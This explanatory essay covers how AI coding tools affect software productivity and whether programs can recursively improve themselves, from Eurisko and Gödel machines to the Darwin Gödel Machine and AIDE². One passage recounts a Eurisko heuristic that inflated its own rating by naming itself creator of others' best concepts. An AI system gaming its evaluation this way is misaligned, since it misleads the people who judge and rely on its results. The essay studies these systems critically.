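speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose shipping a feature takes 100 hours, and writing the code takes 30 of them. The other 70 go into finding out what users need, design, review, testing and release. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 3 hours and the whole job takes 73, so the team ships 1.37 times as fast. If coding takes no time, the job still takes 70 hours, and the team ships only 1.43 times as fast. The team would gain more by leaving coding as it is and halving the time spent on everything else, which would bring the total to 65 hours.

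The calculation assumes that the other work stays the same. If AI-written code needs ten more hours of review, the job takes 83 hours, and the gain shrinks to a factor of 1.20.

Demirer and colleagues fitted a more detailed model of this kind to their results for autocomplete. At each stage, output depends on what the previous stage supplies and on how much human work goes into turning it into something larger, such as a set of edited files into a coherent change. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* and the human work stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

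(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. Applying it four more times gives 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.10. If the number of lines were infinite, the first term would disappear, and the model would still predict only about 9% more releases. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and its two fitted numbers can't capture how real teams work. But it shows why a large increase in code can lead to only a small increase in releases.

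### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In its simplest form, Amdahl's law assumes that every feature needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If that assumption holds, the figure can't be right as a measure of features. Even if coding had taken up half of an engineer's time, making it instant could only have doubled both the number of features and the amount of code. So Anthropic's engineers must be writing more code for each hour of other work.

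Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated how much value the extra code adds. In his simplest model, people can partly make up for a shortage of other work with more code, and the value they produce rises by a factor of 8^*p*, where *p* is the share of time they used to spend on coding. That factor is 2.8 if the share was half and 1.9 if it was 30%, as in the example above. Kwa assumes half but settles on a central estimate of about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most.

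These estimates depend on whether a new line is as useful as an old one. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa gives examples of barely useful code that his colleagues would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on one another. He thinks a gain below a factor of two is unlikely, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

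In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), which has run a survey with separate questions about speed and value, warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions like this accurately.

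Anthropic later claimed in its share filing that engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, which makes lines of code look even less useful as a measure. If both figures count the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. It is more plausible that lines of code became easier to produce than that engineers became five times as productive between spring and autumn.

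### Agents that review, test and plan

Amdahl's limit of 1.43 applies only while people do the other 70 hours of work at the old speed. If agents made coding ten times faster and everything else three times faster, the job would take about 26 hours, and the team would ship 3.8 times as fast. Many people who expect large gains from AI are counting on agents to take over the later steps as well.

There is some evidence that agents have begun to help with the stages after coding. In the model fitted to autocomplete, extra code could raise releases by at most about 9%, but people who adopted supervised agents released 20% more. Demirer and colleagues take gains above the model's predictions as a sign that agents help at later stages too, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. Their data end in December 2025. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply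 after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November, so the limits they measured may already be out of date.

Code review has changed the most. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. AI reviewers filled the gap, checking about 84% of pull requests by April 2026, up from about 19% before the target. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

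Even so, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same person in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite in public projects. Agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, though those from four of the five agents drew more comments. People may give agents easier tasks, which would explain part of the difference, since He and colleagues adjusted for author and size. Some changes also merge quickly because nobody else looks at them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI in the open-source projects it covers had no review or comment from anyone else. Changes from people who had contributed little to a project's code merged faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from its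 core members.

Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. The company tested this reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is an improvement, since Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the reviewer's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms engineers have to sort through. Anthropic says human review has still become a bottleneck.

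The evidence on planning is thinner. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but people chose the tasks and another copy of Claude judged the results. In one case Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Users benefit from such fixes even if the company releases no new product. Anthropic also says its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. As building software takes less effort, deciding what is worth building becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

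### Defects, security and maintenance

Faster coding helps little if programmers spend the time they save on repairs. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality at the company they studied. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to add a feature there. But these checks would not detect outages or show whether the code will be harder to change in a year.

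Maintenance work builds up slowly. Suppose every 1,000 lines of the calendar app need one hour of upkeep a month. At 10,000 new lines a month, a year's code needs 120 hours of upkeep a month, less than one full-time job. At 50,000 new lines a month, it needs 600 hours, or nearly four full-time jobs. If agents do the upkeep, people could spend much less time on it, but somebody would still have to check the agents' repairs.

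Studies disagree on whether AI makes software harder to maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that open-source projects sped up in the short term after adopting the AI code editor Cursor, but their code became more complex in the long term. Popescu and colleagues (2026) found that code written by agents is later changed more than code written by people. Feiyang Xu and colleagues (2025) found that after open-source projects adopted GitHub Copilot, experienced programmers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. But *Echoes of AI* (2026), a controlled experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, found no penalty for AI-assisted code when programmers extended code that others had written with or without AI. A short experiment can better isolate the effect of AI, but it can't reproduce years of accumulated changes.

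Security flaws are a particular worry because code that contains them can still pass every ordinary test. Veracode, which sells security testing, gave more than 100 language models 80 coding tasks that each had a safe and an unsafe solution. Its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* said that 45% of the results contained a known type of flaw. Veracode chose tasks where such flaws are likely, so the figure isn't the share of all AI-written code that is unsafe. The models tested are also now more than a year old. Newer models are also very good at finding flaws. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that fixing flaws fast enough is now harder for defenders than finding them.

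Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code for the company was worse than human engineers' code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. It admits that its staff don't all agree, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

### What chip designers did about checking

Chip designers ran into a similar bottleneck when synthesis tools began producing their gates, and verification became most of the engineering work on a typical chip. Automation is not the only reason, because chips also became far more complex over the same period.

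Chip companies, which face expensive re-spins, hired verification engineers faster than designers. Software companies are responding differently so far. The company that He and colleagues studied let AI do more of the checking, and later let it approve some changes automatically.

Chip designers don't have to read the gates that synthesis produces, because equivalence checkers verify that the gates match the design. A programmer who asks an agent for a feature in plain English has no comparable tool, so AI-written code needs more human checking than synthesised gates do. Yet software companies have less financial reason than chipmakers to pay for that checking, because they can usually fix mistakes after release.

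## What counts as self-improvement

AI agents write some of the software they run on. Anthropic says, for instance, that Claude Code writes most of its own code. People often call this self-improvement, even though a tool can work on itself without getting better, or get better once and then stop.

*Self-application* means running a tool on itself. A program that counts lines of code can count its own lines, but doing so doesn't improve it. *Self-improvement* is a change a system makes to itself that makes it better at its task. *Sustained self-improvement* continues over many rounds, with each gain making further gains easier to find.

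The more common phrase, *recursive self-improvement*, can mean either of the last two. Der Spiegel (2026) explains it as improvement in a loop, without specifying whether the loop keeps going. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of this debate, distinguishes agents that improve themselves repeatedly from agents that also get better at doing so. Agents of the second kind can still gain less from each step than from the one before, so the claim in LessWrong's entry on the term that each step yields exponentially more improvement than the last doesn't follow.

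How far a program can improve itself depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this with a number from nuclear physics called *k*. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Suppose a program's first change to itself makes it 10 points better on some test. If *k* is 0.5, the next rounds add 5 points, then 2.5, and the total never passes 20. If *k* is 1, every round adds another 10 points, and if *k* is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

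The length of a round matters too. In the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because a few arrived late. Yudkowsky notes that if *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Physicists understood uranium well enough to calculate when the pile would reach this point. Nobody can make that calculation for AI research, so *k* only helps to state the question.

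### A compiler that compiles itself

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile its own source code. Suppose they have an old compiler and have written the source code of a new one that produces faster programs.

1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The result uses the new methods but runs slowly, because the old compiler produced it. It needs ten minutes to compile a certain large program.
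2. This slow version translates the same source code again. The result uses the same methods but runs faster, and compiles the large program in six minutes.
3. The fast version translates the source code once more. The result matches the one from step 2 instruction for instruction, and it also needs six minutes.

Step 2 is self-improvement if speed counts as part of the compiler's task. Step 3 is only self-application, because the fast version follows the same rules as the slow one and so gives the same output sooner. The developers of gcc use this to check for errors by having the compiler compile itself repeatedly. If the last two versions differ, something is wrong.

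A compiler could get a little further if it searched for improvements under a time limit, because a faster version would get through more of the search. Suppose the first pass makes it 30% faster, and suppose, generously, that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching. The second pass does 30% more searching and produces a compiler 39% faster than the original. The third reaches 41.7%, and further passes never get it beyond 43%. This compiler does improve its ability to improve itself, but *k* is only 0.3, so the gains soon level off.

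Any larger gain has to come from new methods, which an optimising compiler can't invent. It is designed to preserve what a program does, even when it compiles itself.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University wanted a program that could find new methods. His first attempt, AM (Automated Mathematician), modified and combined mathematical concepts, guided by several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to look for examples of any new concept. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, the share of new concepts worth keeping fell from 62.5% to under 10%. One of the concepts not worth keeping was numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit the number theory AM had moved on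 to.

Lenat therefore built Eurisko, which could revise its own heuristics. As he explains in *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so one heuristic could change another. When he had written heuristics as blocks of code, small changes almost always made them useless. The changes usually made sense only after he designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts.

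Eurisko became known for winning at Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a trillion-credit budget. The program simulated battles, compared the winning fleets with the losing ones, and turned the differences into design rules. One rule was that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. Most players brought about 20 large ships to the 1981 national tournament. Eurisko won with 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured. The organisers changed the game's rules for 1982, but Eurisko won again, partly because many of its general heuristics still applied.

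Eurisko had help from Lenat, who read the results every morning, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%.

Eurisko's work in mathematics is a better test of whether it improved itself, because Lenat counted the results. In about 500 hours, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts, and 11 of them were valuable new heuristics. One was to look first for a fast way to compute a function's inverse if the program would need the inverse even once. Multiplying numbers is quick, for example, but the inverse, finding all the ways to factor a number, is slow. Lenat thought Eurisko would have run better with this rule from the start, so finding it counts as self-improvement. But none of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked.

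Testing a heuristic took Eurisko about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because it might have to build and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helped. Improving the method of discovery was therefore much slower than making discoveries. Johnson also describes a useless heuristic whose rating kept rising because it found the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Eurisko did make some parts of itself more efficient, but when Lenat let it rewrite the code that controlled its search, this "always resulted in bugs".

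Haase observes in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Lenat later concluded that AM and Eurisko had both failed as systems for creative discovery, and turned to Cyc, a project to give a computer a vast store of everyday knowledge. Eurisko is good evidence that a program can have access to its own rules and still run out of improvements. It is weaker evidence about current AI systems, which start with far more knowledge than Lenat could enter by hand.

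### People and machines as one system

If a program and the people who work on it count as one system, examples of self-improvement are much easier to find. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the essayist Tim Tyler argues that such a system already exists, and calls it the "man-machine symbiosis". Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that surpasses every human. Tyler thinks an intelligence explosion only requires an intelligent system that can modify itself, and he counts civilisation as one. He points out that nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and that programmers already rely on tools that reorganise code, test it and find errors in it.

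Tyler expects no sudden jump when people leave the loop, because machines will already be writing most of the code and people will be reviewing it less and less often. Something like this happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a shrinking share of the pull requests. This evidence covers only one company over a short period, and it doesn't show that the pace of improvement will stay smooth.

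Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a similar argument that the software engineer Ramez Naam made in 2010, using Intel as the example. Faster chips let Intel's own computers run better simulations and design software, which take over more of the engineers' work on the next chip. Like most large technology companies, Intel nevertheless grew more slowly in percentage terms as it got bigger. Naam concluded that feedback that speeds up growth usually meets other feedback that slows it down.

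His evidence is about the size of companies, and a company can run short of new customers while its chips keep improving just as fast. Vinding makes a stronger point about bottlenecks. Even if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, they would soon be limited by hardware and energy, which depend on the rest of the economy.

The economist Robin Hanson made a related case in a debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Tools often help improve other tools, and sometimes a group of them improves very quickly. Hanson thinks these bursts usually end soon, and that at most three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

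Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools don't seem to have made the team much more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argues that this is because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

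### Bonds and coupons

Yudkowsky agreed that these loops exist but thought most of them too weak to matter. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He spends the interest too, so his income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there.

If the friend instead put $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvested four fifths of the payments, his holdings would grow by 4% a year. After 30 years he would have about $324,000, and his yearly payments would have risen from $5,000 to over $16,000. That counts as sustained even though the percentage growth rate never changes. Yudkowsky tells the two cases apart by imagining that money falls from the sky. If the friend reinvests part of it, his income stays higher and he uses the extra to buy more bonds. If he buys $100 of bonds a year whatever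 happens, the money makes no lasting difference.

Yudkowsky compares the self-compiling compiler to a single bond. In the comments on his post, he compares Engelbart's tools and Eurisko to bonds that paid too little to buy many more.

He then attributes to Tyler the statement that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler replied under the post that he had never said that sentence and had been talking about something slightly different, but was happy to defend the claim that Moore's law comes from a process in which each generation of technology speeds up the next.

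### Computers from 1998 or 2018

In the windfall test for Intel, its engineers in 2008 either have to work with computers from 1998 or receive computers from 2018, sealed so that they can't copy the technology inside. Yudkowsky guessed that little would change in either case, and that chips would take perhaps 19 months to double in power with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18. He thought Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on computing, so computing was probably not what limited its progress.

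Doubling every 18 months for ten years multiplies computing power by about 100. If that hundredfold increase shortens the doubling time only from 18 months to 17, each doubling of computing power speeds up progress by a little under 1%. There would be a feedback loop, but the pace of progress would take most of a century to double.

Commenters objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a machine from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could connect many old computers. A former Intel employee who signed as Jed disagreed, because software that runs well on many processors at once is hard to write and even harder to change. He had worked in the part of the company that develops manufacturing processes, and he thought more computing power sped up progress, probably almost in proportion. For instance, engineers have to find the slowest signal paths in a chip, and a better simulation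 lets them leave smaller safety margins. Yudkowsky thanked him and admitted he hadn't known how much Intel depended on physical simulations.

When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Jed guessed that a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. But he cautiously assumed that developing the manufacturing process would take as long as before, since much of that work is physical experiments. The manufacturing process also limits how many transistors fit on a chip.

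If that is right, the two halves of the test could have very different answers. Suppose designers and process engineers work in parallel, and each group needs 18 months per generation. If computers were a hundred times faster, the designers might finish in a week, but the chip would still take 18 months because the process engineers would not be done. With computers a hundred times slower, everybody would be waiting for the designers. Intel could limit the delay by making simpler chips, such as ones that repeat the same processor core many times, but it would still lose more than a month.

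Yudkowsky's guess may therefore be roughly right for computers from 2018 and badly wrong for computers from 1998. The commenters showed that Intel needed modern computers, but that doesn't mean even better ones would speed up its work much.

Tyler also objected that Intel's chips help people elsewhere who write the design tools or make other parts of the computers Intel uses. A test that changes only the computers on Intel's desks leaves out this help. Nobody can run a test that includes it, but the historical record is a rough substitute. Computers improved enormously throughout the economy after the early 1970s, yet Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of chip density came to need far more researchers. The faster computers did not help enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

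### Researchers who run on their own chips

For contrast, Yudkowsky imagines a strong loop in which the researchers are software copies of human minds, running on the chips they design, so that faster chips make them think faster. He calls this "not the tiniest bit realistic" and uses it only to show how such a loop would affect the growth curve.

When researchers think at constant speed, the speed of computers, *s*, grows exponentially with time:

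*s* = e^*t*.

If *s* doubles every 18 months, one unit of *t* is about 26 months, the time in which *s* grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. Now let *y* be the amount of thinking time that the researchers have experienced. Yudkowsky assumes that progress depends on thinking time, so that *s* = e^*y*. Since the researchers run on the chips, *s* is also the rate at which they gain thinking time:

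d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*.

If *y* starts at 0, the solution is *y* = −ln(1 − *t*), which goes to infinity when *t* reaches 1, after about 26 months.

If the researchers move to new chips only after each doubling in speed, every doubling takes them 18 months of thinking. But because they think faster on each new generation of chips, the second doubling takes only nine calendar months, and the third takes four and a half.

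| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 | 18 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 9 | 27 | 4 times |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 31.5 | 8 times |
| 4th | 2.25 | 33.75 | 16 times |
| 10th | 0.035 (about a day) | 35.96 | 1,024 times |

The intervals add up to 36 months, however many doublings there are. The equation gives 26 months because in it the researchers benefit from each small gain immediately.

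This system easily passes the windfall test. If given chips from six doublings ahead, the researchers would work 64 times as fast, whereas Intel's human engineers might save a month.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that infinite speed is physically impossible. At some point research would stop producing faster chips, at least for a while. But if the researchers were running at 64 times normal speed, ten years of their work without a faster chip would take only 57 calendar days.

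The model also assumes that everything else speeds up with the researchers, including their robots, factories and customers. If three of the 18 months instead go into physical steps that take the same time however fast anyone thinks, the doublings take 18 months, then 10.5, then 6.75 and so on, but never less than three. Even one fixed step would turn the explosion into steady growth, six times as fast as before.

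Another assumption is that Moore's law depends on how long researchers think, not on calendar time. Past data can't confirm this, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, because people have always thought at the same speed. Past progress also depended on a growing number of researchers, so the number of copies would have to grow on their faster schedule too. That might be possible, since software is easy to copy. Yudkowsky left this out, along with the possibility of making the researchers smarter, which he considered the more important part of the problem.

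Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it lacked the usual elements of even the simplest growth models. Economists normally include workers, machines and investment, and in most of their models, doubling one of these alone less than doubles output. He also objected to the word "recursive", which can mean accelerating growth or only that several things help each other grow. Many loops of the second kind never accelerate, so anyone who claims that a given loop accelerates has to show it.

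Yudkowsky replied that he was comparing a system whose output feeds back into the speed of its work with one whose output doesn't. The equation is fine for that comparison, but Hanson is right that it can't forecast anything, because the result depends on the assumed link between thinking time and speed. If speed stays constant, thinking time grows linearly. If speed rises in proportion to thinking time, growth is exponential. If speed rises with the square of thinking time, thinking time becomes infinite at a finite date, as in Yudkowsky's model.

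### What chip-making can show about software

For decades, chipmakers automated one design step after another, using computers that kept getting faster, and chips improved at a fairly steady pace. So a product can help design its successor, and machines can do most of the detailed work, without progress speeding up.

Chip-making is much weaker evidence for what would happen if machines also took over the slow steps, because they haven't. People still write and check the RTL, process engineers still run physical experiments, and factories take years to build.

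Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so a company can start using a new version of a program within minutes. This is one reason Yudkowsky thinks an AI that rewrites its own code could improve much faster than chips did. But AI development has its own slow steps. If a coding agent halves the time people spend writing the code for a training run, the run itself still takes just as long.

Yudkowsky's test would also work for AI companies. It would measure how much sooner the generation after next year's models would arrive if researchers were given next year's models now, in sealed boxes. Anthropic's survey of how much more its research staff produce with AI is closer to the other half of the test, in which the engineers lose their modern computers. People can depend heavily on a tool, as Intel's designers did, and still gain little from a better one if something else limits their work.

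## Programs that rewrite their own code

When Eurisko rewrote the code that controlled its search, it always introduced bugs. A program that changes itself needs a way to reject faulty changes before it relies on them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed requiring a mathematical proof that each change helps. The self-rewriting programs since built with language models mostly run tests instead.

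### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a part that does its ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, and a part that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, or statements assumed to be true. These describe its hardware, its starting code, known facts about its surroundings, and a utility function that scores its expected future success. Computing time, including time spent searching for proofs, lowers the score. The search produces new programs paired with proofs until one proof shows that switching to the new program now would give a higher expected score than keeping the current code. The machine then switches,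 and the new program can replace all of the old code, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine looks up names in a sorted list of 1,000 by reading from the top, which takes about 500 comparisons on average. A rewrite that starts in the middle and rules out half the remaining names at each step needs at most 10. The machine can use its axioms about how long the hardware takes to make a comparison to prove that look-ups will be faster on average. To prove that it should switch, it also needs information about how many look-ups are still to come, because switching takes time too.

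Schmidhuber proved that such a machine doesn't simply adopt the first rewrite that brings a small gain. It compares each rewrite with leaving the code alone, which includes continuing the search and adopting any better rewrite found later. If waiting is worth more, the machine can't prove that it should switch now. The guarantee depends on the machine's axioms, its resources and its initial proof search.

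Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version was elusive until capable language-model agents arrived, but those agents don't prove that their changes help. Searching for proofs is slow, because checking every proof in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher is more efficient than that, but it still can't adopt an improvement unless it can prove in the time available that the change helps.

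The axioms are probably a bigger obstacle. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which seems bound to help a coding agent but might confuse one that works differently. Hardware follows exact rules, but nobody can write down axioms for how a language model will react to a new tool, so there is nothing to base the proof on.

Even with unlimited computing power, the machine might be unable to prove that a useful rewrite helps. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms of this kind that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Such axioms also can't prove their own consistency, so the machine has to assume that its standard of proof is reliable. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either if no proof exists, but humans don't need proofs, since engineers usually just try a change and see what happens.

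### Testing in place of proof

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes a program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code. It starts with a short program, called an *improver*, that prompts the model for better versions of any code it receives, including its own. STOP scores each new improver by how much it improves solutions to other tasks, and the best one does the next round of rewriting. The idea is that a program that is good at improving other programs will probably be good at improving itself. The language model stays the same, so any gains come from using it better.

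Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to whole coding agents. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) began with a simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Each round had five steps:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of agents, which at first held only the starting agent. It favoured agents with high scores and few children, but every agent had some chance.
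2. The parent examined the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent added the feature to its own code, which produced a child.
4. The child attempted ten coding tasks, and if it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more. The most promising children attempted another 140.
5. If the child ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it had scored worse than its parent.

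After 80 rounds, the best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred significant language model fees.

Most of the improvements were practical. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage, and they made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. These changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best evolved agent scored 59.5%. The improvements also carried over between benchmarks, though unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score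 by only 4.5 points.

Some of the apparent progress during the search was probably luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both. An agent chosen for the highest score in a large group tends to do worse on other tasks. If 80 equally good agents had a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, they would solve 30 on average, but the luckiest would typically solve about 39. Retesting the winner on new tasks would remove this effect.

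Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with the starting agent making every edit. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off well below the full system's. This is the best evidence that the evolved agents had become better at improving agents, as well as at fixing bugs. In another comparison, each round had to build on the latest agent instead of choosing from the archive, so one bad edit could hold back every later agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would not have produced it.

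The system could not change its own rules for choosing which agents to keep and which to use as parents. Some successors changed this part of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes another successor, Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

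### Better edits and fewer tests

The DGM bases each edit on one agent's failure at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two other kinds of edit, one based on comparing the same agent's attempts at two tasks and the other on comparing two agents' attempts at the same task.

Suppose an agent fails a task that requires five abilities, only one of which is faulty. If it also fails a second task that requires just two of those five, the fault is probably in one of the two. The chance of guessing the faulty ability rises from one in five to one in two. This works only if both failures have the same cause.

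The system raised the Polyglot score of a fixed open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The evolved scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though part of that score reflects that model's own ability.

To explain their method, Liu and colleagues use a simplified model in which an agent has *L* features, *d* of them faulty, and each task needs *k* features to work. The chance of solving a task is then

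(1 − *d*/*L*)^*k*.

Suppose an agent has 20 features, five of them faulty, and each task needs four features. Repairing the faults one at a time raises the success rate from 32% to 41%, 52%, 66%, 81% and finally 100%. Each repair raises the rate by more than the one before, even if all five faults are equally hard to find. Accelerating gains are therefore weak evidence that an agent is getting better at improving itself. Progress in this model also has to stop, because there are only 20 features to repair.

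In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, removed benchmark tests from the self-improvement loop. In their method, ELITE, a language model proposes several improvements to an agent and builds each one in a separate copy. It then reads the resulting code, decides which changes would work well together, and writes a new agent that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs and can call its tools, but they don't test whether it is better.

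On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM reached 86.7% and HGM 88.3%, both less than two tasks ahead of ELITE, but the DGM took 8.8 times as long as ELITE and HGM took 3.2 times as long. ELITE's performance fell sharply without the automatic checks.

This result suggests that the language model had already learned a good deal about building coding agents, since it could choose useful changes by reading code. Much of the gain in these experiments may therefore come from the model's training, and less from the evolutionary search. If so, improvements could stop once the agent includes the good ideas the model learned. Ren and colleagues claim only that improvement without such tests is feasible in their setting.

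### A research agent that did not speed up its own improvement

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which an outer agent tries to improve an agent that does a kind of AI research by rewriting its code. The research agent receives a working program and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model, and edits the program until its budget runs out. The outer agent keeps a rewrite only if the new version's solutions score higher on data that the research agent never sees. Every version gets the same budget, so none can score higher just by spending more.

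In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that people at Weco AI had developed over two years. Two other runs kept only two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. One of these, improving a weather-forecasting model, was unlike any of the selection tasks.

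The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent alternates between five strategies, including cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It also sends the model short summaries of its history, which made prompts up to 50 times shorter, so it can make more attempts on the same budget.

However, Weco's human-engineered agent did all the rewriting in this run. It was improving a different agent, and none of the seven improvements made Weco's agent better at finding the next one.

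Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They put the improved agent from step 47 in charge of the rewriting and compared it with Weco's agent over three runs each. The average final grades were almost identical, 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's, but with so few runs this could be chance. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that settling the question would cost too much. Of all the experiments, this one tested sustained self-improvement most directly, and it found no clear sign of it.

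### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, improves other programs, not itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and uses language models to repeatedly alter some of the better ones. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people also provide instructions and a starting program, and only high-scoring correct programs go back into the population.

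Specifying the goal can take much longer than starting the search. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its AlphaEvolve experiments on mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used the system, found that they spent many months working out the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

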